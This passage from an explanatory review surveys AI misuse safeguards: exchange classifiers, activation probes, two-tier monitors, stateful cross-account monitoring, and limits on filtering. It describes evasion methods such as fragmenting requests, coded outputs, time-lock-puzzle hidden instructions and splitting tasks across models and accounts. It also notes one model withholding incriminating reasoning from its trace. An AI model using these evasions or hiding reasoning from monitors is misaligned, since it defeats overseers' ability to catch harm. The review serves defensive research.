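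Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers had exploited this gap in the older design. They found two classes of failure. In one, the user scattered fragments of the request through harmless material, which got past the input filter. In the other, the user had the model write its answer in code, which got past the output filter. (They call the scattered-fragment failures "reconstruction attacks", though there the model reconstructs the request and not the withheld knowledge.)

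Such tricks make the model less capable. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, 32.3% under an attack that combined fragments with disguised output, and 49% under another attack. A garbled answer is less useful to someone trying to carry out a difficult procedure, but the gap between the two attacks suggests that a more careful attacker could find one that impairs the model less.

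The researchers replaced the pair of filters with an exchange classifier. It scores the request by itself, then scores the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the request as context. Fragments that looked harmless in the request often become recognisable once the model starts assembling them. The researchers didn't need to train a new classifier because they could run their input filter on the answer as well. This used about 50% more compute than the older pair because the input filter was a larger model than the old output filter.

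Paid attackers tested both designs. An attack counted as a serious failure if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's answer. The older pair had 13 serious failures in 695,000 test queries, and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, a little under half the rate.

The difference in failure rates could be luck, since the exchange classifier failed only twice and the older system's rate would have produced about four failures in 226,000 queries. The time attackers needed also suggests that the exchange classifier is harder to defeat, though those numbers are small too. Four attacks on the older system worked on all eight questions, and their inventors reported spending an average of 27 hours on each attack. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours.

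### A cheap filter in front of an expensive one

Running a capable classifier on every exchange wastes compute, because nearly all exchanges are harmless. Cunningham and colleagues next built a two-stage cascade, in which a small classifier checks every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger one. Only the larger classifier can refuse, so the small one can raise many false alarms, each of which only triggers a second check.

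About 10% of traffic went on to the larger classifier. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this reduced the compute needed by a factor of 5.4 compared with the single exchange classifier. The cascade had five serious failures in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as the single classifier. However, if the small classifier passes a harmful exchange as clean, the larger one never reads it, a weakness the single classifier doesn't have. The researchers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of their known attacks, but this is weaker evidence that it would catch attacks they hadn't collected.

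None of the paid testers found an attack on the cascade that answered all eight questions in the required detail. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks, using automated tools and substantial effort. They broke this cascade, not the final system, which Anthropic built later and whose first stage works differently. Their success still shows that a bounty programme can miss attacks that determined experts find, which is a reason for caution about the final system's test results.

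### Probes on the model's internal states

Even the small classifier in the cascade is a separate language model, which has to read the whole exchange again after the guarded model has already read it. An activation probe avoids this by reusing the guarded model's own computation. As the model processes each token, every layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

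zₜ = Wᵀψₜ + b

Here ψₜ is a single list of the activations from all the model's layers at token t, W is the list of learned weights, and b is a constant that shifts the total up or down. A positive zₜ counts as evidence of harm and a negative one as evidence against it. The probe converts the score into a probability using σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.5 when z is 0 and approaches 1 as z grows.

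Scores for single tokens jump about, and one odd word could cut off a harmless answer. In training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore averaged the scores over a sliding window of the latest 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose that 15 tokens score −4 and one scores +10. The +10 token alone would give a probability of harm above 0.999, but the average over the 16-token window is about −3.1, which gives a probability of about 0.04, so the answer continues. If the text is harmful, the scores stay high for many tokens and the average rises. The researchers tried several window lengths and got worse results with windows much shorter or longer than 16 tokens. In use, the probe replaces the window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

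Averaging doesn't solve another problem with the training data, which is that each example has one label for the whole exchange. Two answers might begin with the same harmless paragraph, after which one turns dangerous and the other doesn't. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. The researchers instead weighted the error at each token by

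wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

The sum in the denominator covers all the scored tokens, so the weights add up to 1. The setting τ, which the researchers fixed at 1, controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Tokens that the probe scores as harmless get almost no weight, so the probe can score the shared opening as harmless without penalty even when the answer later turns dangerous. A confident alarm in a harmless answer gets a lot of weight and a heavy penalty. That matches how the filter works in practice, where a single alarm ends the answer.

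The probe takes very little compute to run. The researchers estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier. On roughly 7,000 recorded attack exchanges, the probe did better than the cascade's small classifier and almost as well as the large one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Averaging the probe's score with the large classifier's worked better than using either alone, apparently because the two make somewhat different mistakes.

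A probe might detect the model inferring, without writing it down, that City 50337 is Paris, but these experiments don't test that. The probe learned to reproduce the judgements of a classifier that reads text, so it learned which internal states accompany harmful text. To train it to detect unwritten inferences, a developer would need examples of models making them.

### The final system and its results

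In the final system, a probe screens every exchange. If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or one query in 2,000. They compare this with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported. But most of that improvement came before the new designs. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older pair of filters, the pair refused only 0.073% of traffic.

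| System | Serious failures in testing | Computing cost compared with the older pair | Refusals of real traffic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older pair: input filter and output filter | 13 in 695,000 queries | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 in 569,000 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system: probe, then probe and classifier | 1 in 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

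By this comparison, the final system refuses slightly more than the cascade and costs about an eighth as much. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one serious failure, after 30 hours of work. None found an attack that worked on all eight questions. Together, the three newer systems had eight serious failures in 993,000 queries, compared with the nearly 19 expected at the older pair's rate. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the questions and rewards changed during the testing.

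Later evidence is less encouraging. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports one attack that got 92% to 100% of its queries past the deployed classifier on three Claude models, while reducing the models' capability by less than 5%. The test used only 25 biology prompts, but rates that high are convincing even in a small sample. The January figures are best read as measuring how much work a paid crowd needed to break the system that winter.

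Anthropic's refusal figures also cover all traffic, most of which has nothing to do with weapons, so they are weak evidence of how often the filter interrupts a toxicologist. The probe's extra false alarms on scientific questions suggest that working scientists face more than their share of them. This matters for a safeguard against reconstruction because the legitimate questions that most resemble reconstruction come from people who know the subject.

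Google has also put probes into public versions of Gemini to detect help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing probe designs worked poorly on text much longer than their training examples. New designs fixed that, but handling long conversations and deliberate attacks also required more varied training data. Length matters here because a model that assembles an answer from many documents is working with the kind of long text on which the earlier probes failed. Like Anthropic, Google's researchers got the best accuracy for the money by pairing a probe with a language model that reads the text.

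### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI guards GPT-6 Astra with a similar arrangement, separate from its misalignment monitor. The misuse monitor scans all conversations. Its first tier is a set of fast classifiers, some using text and others using activations, that check only whether the content concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If any classifier flags the content, the second tier, a language model trained to reason about safety, determines where the response falls in a detailed list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high enough.

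Anthropic's first stage looks for signs of an attack, while OpenAI's looks for a subject. Sorting by subject has an advantage against reconstruction. A model that derives a withheld procedure from ordinary chemistry may never use a forbidden phrase, but it will be writing about chemistry the whole time, so the derivation should reach the second tier. However, the second-tier model, which is more expensive to run, must also read every harmless conversation about chemistry. Neither approach helps with City 50337, which belongs to no dangerous subject, so the navigation company would have to supply its own filter.

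For higher-risk uses, OpenAI adds activation classifiers that run while the model answers. If the model's internal states suggest that it is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the answer. Otherwise the text resumes after a short wait. This deals with the timing problem of streaming filters because a false alarm delays the answer instead of blocking it. The developer can therefore set the first threshold low and stop a dangerous answer before much of it appears. Each new model needs its own activation classifiers because internal patterns differ between models.

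SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested Astra with safeguards on. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%. Its miss rate was therefore about 17% and its false-positive rate nearly 5%. The false-positive rate is about a hundred times Anthropic's flag rate of 0.05%, but mostly because the test consisted of biology questions and Anthropic's traffic did not. The miss rate also needs some care, because SecureBio had noted when testing Sol that answers which aren't refusals vary a good deal in how risky they are.

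### Goals that the model has to infer

The model's own refusal training is a further defence behind these filters, and it might work here if a model that can assemble scattered fragments can also recognise what they add up to. Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this on 15 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*

The researchers took 100 harmful requests from a public collection and presented each in four ways. In the control version, the full request appeared somewhere in the text. The other three versions contained only fragments of the request, which the model had to combine. The hardest version also left out a connecting idea, which the model had to supply. Every version ended with the same neutral question about the information provided. The researchers tested each version with no surrounding text and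 then inside passages of about 16,000 and 64,000 tokens from old books. They counted a response as safe unless a language model acting as judge decided that it completely fulfilled the harmful request.

When the request appeared in full, an average of 100% of responses were safe with no surrounding text and 95% were safe in the longest passages. When the model had to infer the request, those averages fell to 55% and 42%. In the longest passages of this kind, GPT-5.2 responded safely in 75% to 82% of cases, depending on the version, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in 2% to 14%. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models, which may do better.

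GPT-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, could usually work out what the fragments meant but often complied with harmful requests anyway. It assembled harmless requests correctly at least 95% of the time, even in the longest passages. At the same length, only 40% of its responses to harmful requests in the hardest version were safe. Confusion caused by long texts therefore does not seem to explain most of the unsafe responses.

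Fu and colleagues found that the larger GPT-oss-120b responded safely more often when it reasoned more before answering. In the longest passages, its share of safe responses rose from 12% at the lowest reasoning setting to 40% at the middle one and 63% at the highest. The improvement may have come from better recognition of harm. In the smaller model's traces, the model combined the fragments without recognising the result as harmful in 73% of cases at the lowest setting and 13% at the highest. In another 10% of cases at the highest setting, it added a warning but still complied. The researchers caution that reading traces can't establish that better recognition caused the improvement.

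Extra safety training raised a small reasoning model's rate of safe responses to the fragmented requests from 34% to 82%, but it also raised the model's refusal rate on harmless prompts in a separate test from under 2% to 41%. These results are for the better of two versions trained this way.

The study is biased in the models' favour because it counted responses as safe even when they carried out most of a harmful request or when the model failed to assemble the fragments at all. It also tested the models' own refusals, not separate filters. An exchange classifier has an easier task than the model did because it reads the answer after the model has put the fragments together. If the answer states the restricted knowledge plainly, the classifier does not have to infer the user's goal.

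### Why no efficient filter can be complete

Developers improve filters by finding failures and training against them. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* that, under certain assumptions, filters still could not catch everything.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic device from the 1990s for sending a message that nobody can read until they have done a fixed amount of work. In the classic version, the puzzle consists of a number r and a large number n, which is the product of two secret primes p and q. The solution is

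r^(2ᵗ) mod n

that is, the remainder after squaring r over and over, t times, and dividing by n. Nobody knows a way to skip steps without knowing p and q, and extra computers don't help because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The person who made the puzzle does know p and q. That person can replace the enormous exponent 2ᵗ with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) and reach the same solution in a small number of steps. Making the puzzle is therefore quick and solving it is slow.

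Ball and colleagues encrypt a harmful instruction, using the solution to a puzzle as the key. They hide the puzzle and the encrypted instruction in the random choices made in writing an ordinary-looking request. Anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle cannot tell these choices from real randomness, so they cannot tell the request from an innocent one. A model with enough time can recover the choices, solve the puzzle and follow the instruction. A filter that runs much faster than the model doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, so it must either let the harmful request through or block innocent requests that look the same.

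This worst-case result shows that a model could exist for which no fast input filter works. The researchers designed the model in the proof to look for hidden puzzles and follow what it finds, and no developer has a reason to build such a model on purpose. The proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, that legitimate requests are varied enough to hide things in, and that the filter can't read the model's weights or internal states.

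A second theorem covers output filters and holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. It applies only where harm is hard to recognise from the answer itself, for instance in a business plan with a subtly discriminatory effect. If an expert can look at an answer and see that it contains a forbidden procedure, the theorem doesn't rule out a filter that does the same. Much restricted knowledge can be recognised this way, so the theorem about inputs is probably more relevant to reconstruction.

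Each assumption also suggests a defence. A hospital that accepts only a fixed menu of questions leaves little room to hide anything. A developer can run a filter as powerful as the guarded model, though this takes more compute. An activation probe reads the model's internal states after the model has done the unlocking, so the theorem doesn't rule it out, but nothing guarantees that it works. A transformer can't do long chains of squaring in one forward pass, so a real model would have to write down much of the work in its reasoning trace, where a monitor could notice that it was solving a strange puzzle instead of answering a question.

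Ball and colleagues also tested real filters on 1,097 known jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter filter from Meta, missed 34% of them, and Google's 2-billion-parameter ShieldGemma missed 79%. When the researchers encoded the prompts so that the model had to decode them, Llama Guard 2's miss rate rose to between 66% and 88%. These filters are small and old, and the codes were far simpler than a time-lock puzzle, but the results illustrate the principle that a filter misses content it lacks the compute to decode.

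The researchers conclude that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. That seems too strong as practical advice, because Anthropic's system added about 1% to the cost of running the model and still made serious failures rare among paid attackers. The theorem does mean that developers are wrong to promise customers that a cheap, external filter will catch every attack.

### What filters and traces add to each other

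The output filter matters most when the trace is empty or unreadable, as it can be when a model absorbed the answer from scattered hints or reasons in internal states. A readable trace can also omit incriminating information. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include such information there. An exchange classifier doesn't depend on the trace. If the question contains the code number and the answer names Paris, the classifier can flag the pairing, as long as the company has told it that the pairing is confidential.

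A filter still has to recognise restricted content to block it. Anthropic trained its classifiers on examples that other models wrote, and a model that derives withheld knowledge from first principles might reach it in a form that those examples don't cover. The filter would probably still recognise an unusual route to a known poison as chemistry it should stop, but it might miss an unusual fact about a hospital patient because the fact might not resemble anything restricted.

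Trace monitoring helps when the answer looks harmless. An exchange classifier may treat the code number as sensitive and still miss the connection between a stew and a city, but the model may spell out that connection in its trace. Trace monitoring also helps with coded answers, because a model usually has to work out an answer before disguising it, and if the task is hard enough, some of that work is likely to appear in plain words.

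Fu's results suggest that a separate monitor could also use the trace. In the most common failure at low effort, the model assembled the harmful goal but didn't identify it as harmful. A monitor reading the same trace could judge the assembled goal without searching 64,000 tokens for the fragments. This would work only if the model had written the goal down, and at the lowest setting the traces averaged only 311 characters.

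Each of the two safeguards can therefore catch what the other misses within a single exchange. Both need some record of earlier requests to stop a user who collects the pieces over several days.

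## What if the knowledge leaves in pieces?

Every filter described so far judges a single exchange, so decomposition gets past it without any disguise. When a user collects distances from City 50337 one at a time, none of the navigation company's answers is confidential, because the only secret is the city's name, which the system never states.

A more accurate classifier would not help, because each answer is correctly classified as permissible and the harm comes from combining them. The company could refuse to give the distance to Santiago, but then it would also refuse every freight firm that ships goods there. The defender's two remaining options are to limit how much each harmless answer reveals or to judge requests together.

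### Leaks through safe answers

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, set out the problem formally. A *security adversary*, in their terms, tries to force a forbidden output from the model, as a jailbreak does, and a defender can tell whether it worked by reading the output. An *inferential adversary* wants to learn something and does not care which outputs supply it. To measure that kind of success, the researchers compared what the adversary believed before and after the conversation:

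leakage = p₁ · log(p₁ / p₀)

Here p₀ is the probability the adversary assigned to the correct answer beforehand, and p₁ is the probability afterwards. The logarithm measures how much the belief grew, and multiplying by p₁ gives less weight to growth that leaves the adversary nearly as ignorant as before. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 counts a hundred times as much as a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, although both are ninefold.

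The experiment used multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry that the filter Llama Guard 3 had flagged as unsafe. The same filter checked all inputs to and outputs from a larger model. When a small open model, Mistral-7B, collected the larger model's answers to harmless-looking sub-questions, the average leakage in biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for an automated jailbreak. The filter flagged an average of 0.34 of the roughly six exchanges per attempt, compared with 1.15 exchanges for the jailbreak. In chemistry, the gap between the two methods was small enough to be chance with Mistral-7B, but not with a second model. Answering a multiple-choice question is also much easier than carrying out a procedure.

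A developer could respond by capping the leakage. Glukhov and colleagues describe a mechanism, borrowed from surveys on sensitive subjects, that sometimes gives the real answer and otherwise returns a blank. If the worst possible answer leaks L and the developer allows ε per question, the model answers with probability ε / L. When the answers are independent, the allowances add up over a conversation. If L is 0.5 and the developer wants ten questions together to leak no more than 0.5, each question may leak 0.05, so the model answers one question in ten.

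Honest users get the same blanks, and the researchers prove that any mechanism with such a cap limits what these users can learn, especially where their questions overlap with the forbidden ones. They compare this with the history of data privacy. Data owners used to strip the names from a dataset and consider it anonymous, until researchers identified people from unusual combinations of the remaining details. The modern remedy, differential privacy, adds enough random noise that no single person's data affects the published results much. Noise is less reliable against someone who keeps asking questions. GPT-3.5, for instance, identified Paris from thousands of noisy distances.

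The pieces don't have to come from one model. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested 300 requests for a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, refused. Llama 2 70B, a weaker open model, seldom refused but usually failed to write a working program. Neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone, but the two together succeeded 43% of the time, with Opus contributing only secure code. GPT-4 judged the results instead of security experts, but lenient judging can't easily explain such a large increase.

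Those models are old, but *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern with newer ones. The open model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them when it could hand narrow jobs to GPT-5.2, which never received the whole task. A developer who tests a model by itself will therefore underestimate what people can do with it, and the developer's logs will record only part of the work.

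Splitting a task doesn't always work. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, began with 491 harmful programming tasks that two commercial models refused outright. An open model without refusal training then tried to divide each task into permissible requests. The answers worked and fitted together for 262 of the 491 tasks. Code also comes with automatic tests that show whether the pieces fit, which most laboratory procedures lack.

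### Monitors that remember the conversation

The simplest stateful monitor rereads the whole conversation whenever something new arrives. Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues built small, cheap monitors like this in 2025, along with a test set called DecomposedHarm. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes how the test set turns harmful jobs for AI agents into series of innocent-looking sub-tasks, which people then checked. Chen and colleagues found that mixing random harmless sub-tasks into a series made it harder to recognise.

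Pramod and colleagues expanded this set into full conversations, in which an agent carries out the sub-tasks with simulated tools. There were 582 harmful conversations, each with three to thirteen sub-requests, and 583 harmless ones for comparison. They also built a harder version with harmless requests spliced in. They ran 17 monitor configurations on the benchmark, including Chen's prompts, and measured whether and when each monitor first raised an alarm. An alarm counted as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carried out the overall goal.

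These are the results for five monitors, all run on the open model Gemma 4 and set to raise alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations. The researchers chose the best alarm threshold for each column, so the threshold may differ between the two.

| What the monitor judges | Harmful conversations caught | First alarm well timed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
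| The whole conversation, for the intent behind the tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that one step extracts and a second step scores | 93% | 50% |
| All requests and tool results so far, with one of Chen's prompts | 95% | 26% |

Memory cuts the miss rate from 22% to about 5%. But the first row is surprisingly good for a monitor with no memory. Many of the individual steps must have looked suspicious on their own, unlike the distances from City 50337.

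Nearly all of the badly timed alarms came too early. In the 21 that the researchers examined, the alarm often fell on a preparatory step, and in one case nothing harmful had happened yet. For restricted knowledge, an early alarm is better than a late one, but a monitor that fires during preparation also stops people who would have gone no further. It may also stop people the model was about to refuse. In conversations where the agent refused at the first harmful point, monitors that judged its actions still raised an alarm 28% to 48% of the time on most models.

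A false-alarm rate of one harmless conversation in ten is also far too high for a public service. Anthropic's final filter system flagged one query in 2,000. Each attack in the benchmark takes place within a single conversation, so a monitor can find the earlier pieces by checking the previous messages. But the user who asks on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday may start a new conversation each time, perhaps under another name.

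### Linking conversations across accounts

Brown and colleagues describe a case that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which attackers used the coding tool Claude Code against about thirty organisations. A separate program divided the operation into small jobs that sounded like routine security work. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Brown's group wanted a monitor that does this during an attack.

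Their system works in four steps:

- An ordinary monitor gives each new request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, using only the conversation that contains it.
- A second model turns that conversation into an embedding, and the system compares it with the centres of existing clusters of similar conversations from all accounts. If none is close enough, it starts a new cluster.
- Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates, and adds up the highest scores.
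- If that total passes a threshold, or the new request is suspicious enough by itself, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse.

Three questions about distances from City 50337 would probably land in the same cluster even if they came from three accounts. None would score high, but several middling scores can together trigger a review. The clusters also keep the system fast. Comparing each request with every earlier conversation would take too long on a busy service, but comparing it with the far fewer cluster centres adds little delay. About 99% of requests waited hardly any longer than under the ordinary monitor.

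The researchers hid attacks on hacking exercises among ordinary coding and web-browsing conversations. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its requests. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused something in 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. The ordinary monitor caught 75% with a similar rate of wrong refusals. With a hundred harmless conversations for each harmful one, both did worse. At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the clustering monitor caught 66% of attacks and the best ordinary monitor caught 55%. The clustering monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier.

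That is a real but modest improvement. In one set with 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean interrupting about 400 harmless conversations. On a public service, attacks are presumably much rarer than one conversation in a hundred. A refusal may also come too late if earlier answers already gave the attacker most of what they needed.

Six testers then attacked the monitor for two months with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that differently worded parts of one attack could end up in neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that old, ambiguous examples stayed in the clusters and caused false alarms. The researchers responded by matching each request to several related clusters and ranking the stored evidence by suspicion. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who try to break a model tend to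 reuse variants of the same prompt across accounts, and these collect in a cluster. Brown and colleagues say the system helps against distributed attacks but does not solve the problem, since someone who works hard enough at concealment can still get through part of a task.

### A service that cannot see who combines the answers

Sun and colleagues asked how well any monitor could do against an attacker whose accounts nobody can link. Suppose three accounts each ask for one distance from City 50337. They may belong to three freight firms or to one attacker. If the company's records are identical in both cases, any rule based on those records will treat the freight firms and the attacker alike. The company can then protect the city's name only by sometimes turning away freight firms.

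The researchers worked out the exact price. Suppose that a task needs several pieces and that legitimate users also ask for each of them, in requests that nobody can tell apart from the attacker's. The attack fails if any one piece is missing, so the service should concentrate on the piece that the fewest legitimate users want. Let D be the number of legitimate requests for that piece and B the number of legitimate requests that the service is willing to block on average. The lowest rate of attack success that any defence can achieve is then

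max(0, 1 − B/D)

Take a task that needs three pieces, which 100, 400 and 1,000 legitimate requests also seek. The rarest piece has 100, so D is 100. If the service may wrongly block 10 requests on average, the attack succeeds at least

1 − 10/100 = 90%

of the time. The service can reach that figure with a weighted coin that comes up "block" one time in ten. When it does, the service refuses everyone who asks for the first piece. On average it turns away 10 legitimate requests, and it stops a single fixed attempt 10% of the time. Spending the same 10 on the second piece would stop only 2.5% of attempts, and on the third only 1%. To stop half of them, the service would have to turn away 50 legitimate requests on average, and to stop all of them, the full 100.

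With several protected tasks, D is the sum of the figures for each task's rarest piece, provided the tasks share no pieces. The formula also assumes that the attacker cannot get the pieces any other way. Repeated tries weaken the protection further.

Better technology would not change the result. The proof already assumes the defender has the complete history of requests, unlimited computing power and perfect knowledge of which piece each request supplies. The only thing the defender doesn't know is who ends up with the answers. The proof also covers anything the service could compute from the requests, including draft answers and the model's activations.

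Trace monitoring misses this for the same reason. The model has no information about where an answer goes next, so even an accurate trace leaves that out. A stateful monitor could use traces to recognise which piece a request supplies, but the proof already assumes that the defender recognises every piece perfectly.

The number of legitimate requests a defender must block depends heavily on whether it can recognise legitimate users. If the freight firms return each week under the same accounts, a request from an unfamiliar account stands out. In Sun's benchmark, an ideal defender with this advantage could stop all single-attempt attacks while blocking about 0.8% of the legitimate requests for the same pieces. If every user looked new, it would have to block 17.5% of those requests.

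### Ten policies on 91 tasks

The benchmark contains 91 harmful programming tasks that together need 365 pieces of code. The researchers also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces and ran tests to check that the answers worked. They tried ten policies and allowed each to block at most 1% of these requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. One policy used no defence, eight were monitors that a company could build, and the tenth had an answer key showing which piece each request supplied.

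The table compares some of these policies on a single attempt, along with a hypothetical defender who knows who combines the answers.

| Policy | Attacks stopped | Matching legitimate requests blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 0% | 0% |
| Clustering across accounts, adapted from Brown and colleagues | 0% | 0% |
| Running summary of earlier requests | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Answer key, with one tally for all users together | 100% | 22.3% |
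| Answer key, with a separate tally for each account | 0% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who combines the answers | 100% | 0% |

The running summary did best of the policies that stayed within the limits. Three other monitors stopped 5% to 6% of attacks but blocked too many legitimate requests. The rows with the answer key show the dilemma most clearly. If the monitor adds up pieces for each account separately, an attack that uses a new account for each piece never reaches a total high enough to cause concern. If it adds them up across all accounts, unrelated users seem to be working together, and more than a fifth of the matching legitimate requests go unanswered.

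Some of these results are shaky because all the matching legitimate requests opened with the same boilerplate. Four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters, so they mostly missed the question itself, and their low scores are weak evidence of how good they are. The answer-key results don't depend on reading the text, though, and they support the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues also found that once they removed the boilerplate, the monitors could barely tell the attacker's requests from the matching legitimate ones.

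The clustering monitor stopped most attacks in Brown's tests and none in Sun's, mainly because the harmless traffic was different. In Brown's tests it was ordinary coding and browsing, which seldom resembles a piece of a cyberattack, while in Sun's it was other people asking for exactly what the attacker wanted. An attack on one company's network may resemble Brown's tests, because its pieces share a target that few other users ask about. Restricted biology is probably closer to Sun's, since thousands of students ask about the same techniques. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that public data don't show who pools answers or which accounts belong together, so nobody outside the AI companies can say how common each case is.

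### Ways around the limit

Since the limit applies to whatever a service can learn from requests, Sun and colleagues suggest bringing in something from outside them. They name several possibilities, which the navigation company could use as follows:

- Reliable linkage. The company opens accounts only for registered businesses, so one customer cannot easily pose as three. Vetting users is the strictest version of this.
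- Costly identities. Each new account needs a deposit or a waiting period, which matters little to a freight firm that opens one and a good deal to someone who needs many.
- Scoped authorisation. A customer can get distances only for the routes in its contract. Someone with no business in Sydney never receives that piece.
- Control over how answers are used. The assistant plans the route inside the company's own software and shows the driver the next turn, so the exact distance never leaves the system.

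The last two don't require the company to know who is working with whom, because they reduce the information available for anyone to combine. They suit a business with predictable customers better than a general chatbot, whose users may legitimately ask about anything. A hospital assistant could limit each doctor to their own patients' records, although a doctor might still infer something from those.

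Large developers already use linkage as a remedy. A business that builds an app on OpenAI's models can attach a *safety identifier* to each request, a string that stands for one end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends these identifiers but doesn't require them. It advises businesses to hash the username or email address, which turns it into a code that is the same every time but hard to reverse. OpenAI can then see that two requests came from the same user without receiving the username or email address. For people who try a product without logging in, the business can send a session ID instead.

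According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company may hold back a user's answers while it runs extra checks if it suspects abuse. If it is highly confident that a violation occurred, it blocks the user's identifier from its models altogether and currently cannot unblock it. The block works only if the business serving the user also has its own controls on blocked users.

Businesses have a good reason to send OpenAI identifiers for their users. When suspicious cybersecurity activity passes certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily cut off access to the models concerned. The whole organisation can lose access if the business sends no identifiers, but if it does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the user in question, after human review and warnings.

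In Sun's terms, an identifier lets OpenAI group one user's requests within one app. It gives no obvious way to connect the same person's accounts in two apps, and a session ID may connect very little. The trigger is also poorly suited to decomposition, because someone who asks only permitted questions commits no high-confidence violation. Account-level enforcement therefore needs a stateful monitor to detect when those questions together could reveal restricted knowledge.

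A milder response than blocking might suit such weak evidence better. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests with both harmless and harmful uses from users flagged as potentially high risk. Another OpenAI safeguard, *safety context*, combines warning signs from different conversations. The company reports testing it on conversations about self-harm and violence, where typically no single message reveals what the user intends. A wrongly suspected toxicologist would lose some answers under the stricter setting but could keep working, so a developer can reasonably apply it on less proof than a ban would need.

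### The privacy cost of a longer memory

To catch someone who returns after a month, a service has to keep its records for a month. Pramod and colleagues describe a monitor as a surveillance mechanism over users' interactions, and a stateful monitor covers more of those interactions for longer. Brown's system stores suspicious conversations from many accounts and shows them to another model whenever a different user's request resembles them, so a request may fail partly because of what other people asked.

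Sun and colleagues note that stronger identity checks reduce access as well as privacy. Some people with good reasons for asking a medical or legal question will not ask it under their own name. The researchers mention privacy-preserving credentials as one possible remedy, which could in principle let users prove that they hold only one account without revealing who they are. The service would still need a history for that account.

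The history can reveal restricted knowledge. A file that shows three accounts collecting distances from City 50337 contains those distances side by side, so anyone who breaks into it can work out that the city is Paris. The company could instead delete the conversations and record only which piece each account received. That would expose less, but it would leave a reviewer with little evidence for judging a freight firm's complaint that the monitor had mistaken it for a spy.

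## Does restricting search, documents and tools help?

An assistant that can search the web or read files may combine the pieces itself, even if no user collects them, or it may find the answer on a page. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that leaving a subject out of a model's training protects much less when the model can get the information this way.

The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, after removing documents about biology relevant to weapons. They tested the models on background knowledge from published papers, which served as a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous procedures. The filtered models knew little about the removed subjects and did about as well as the unfiltered model on most others. Even after further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, they did worse on those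 subjects than the unfiltered model.

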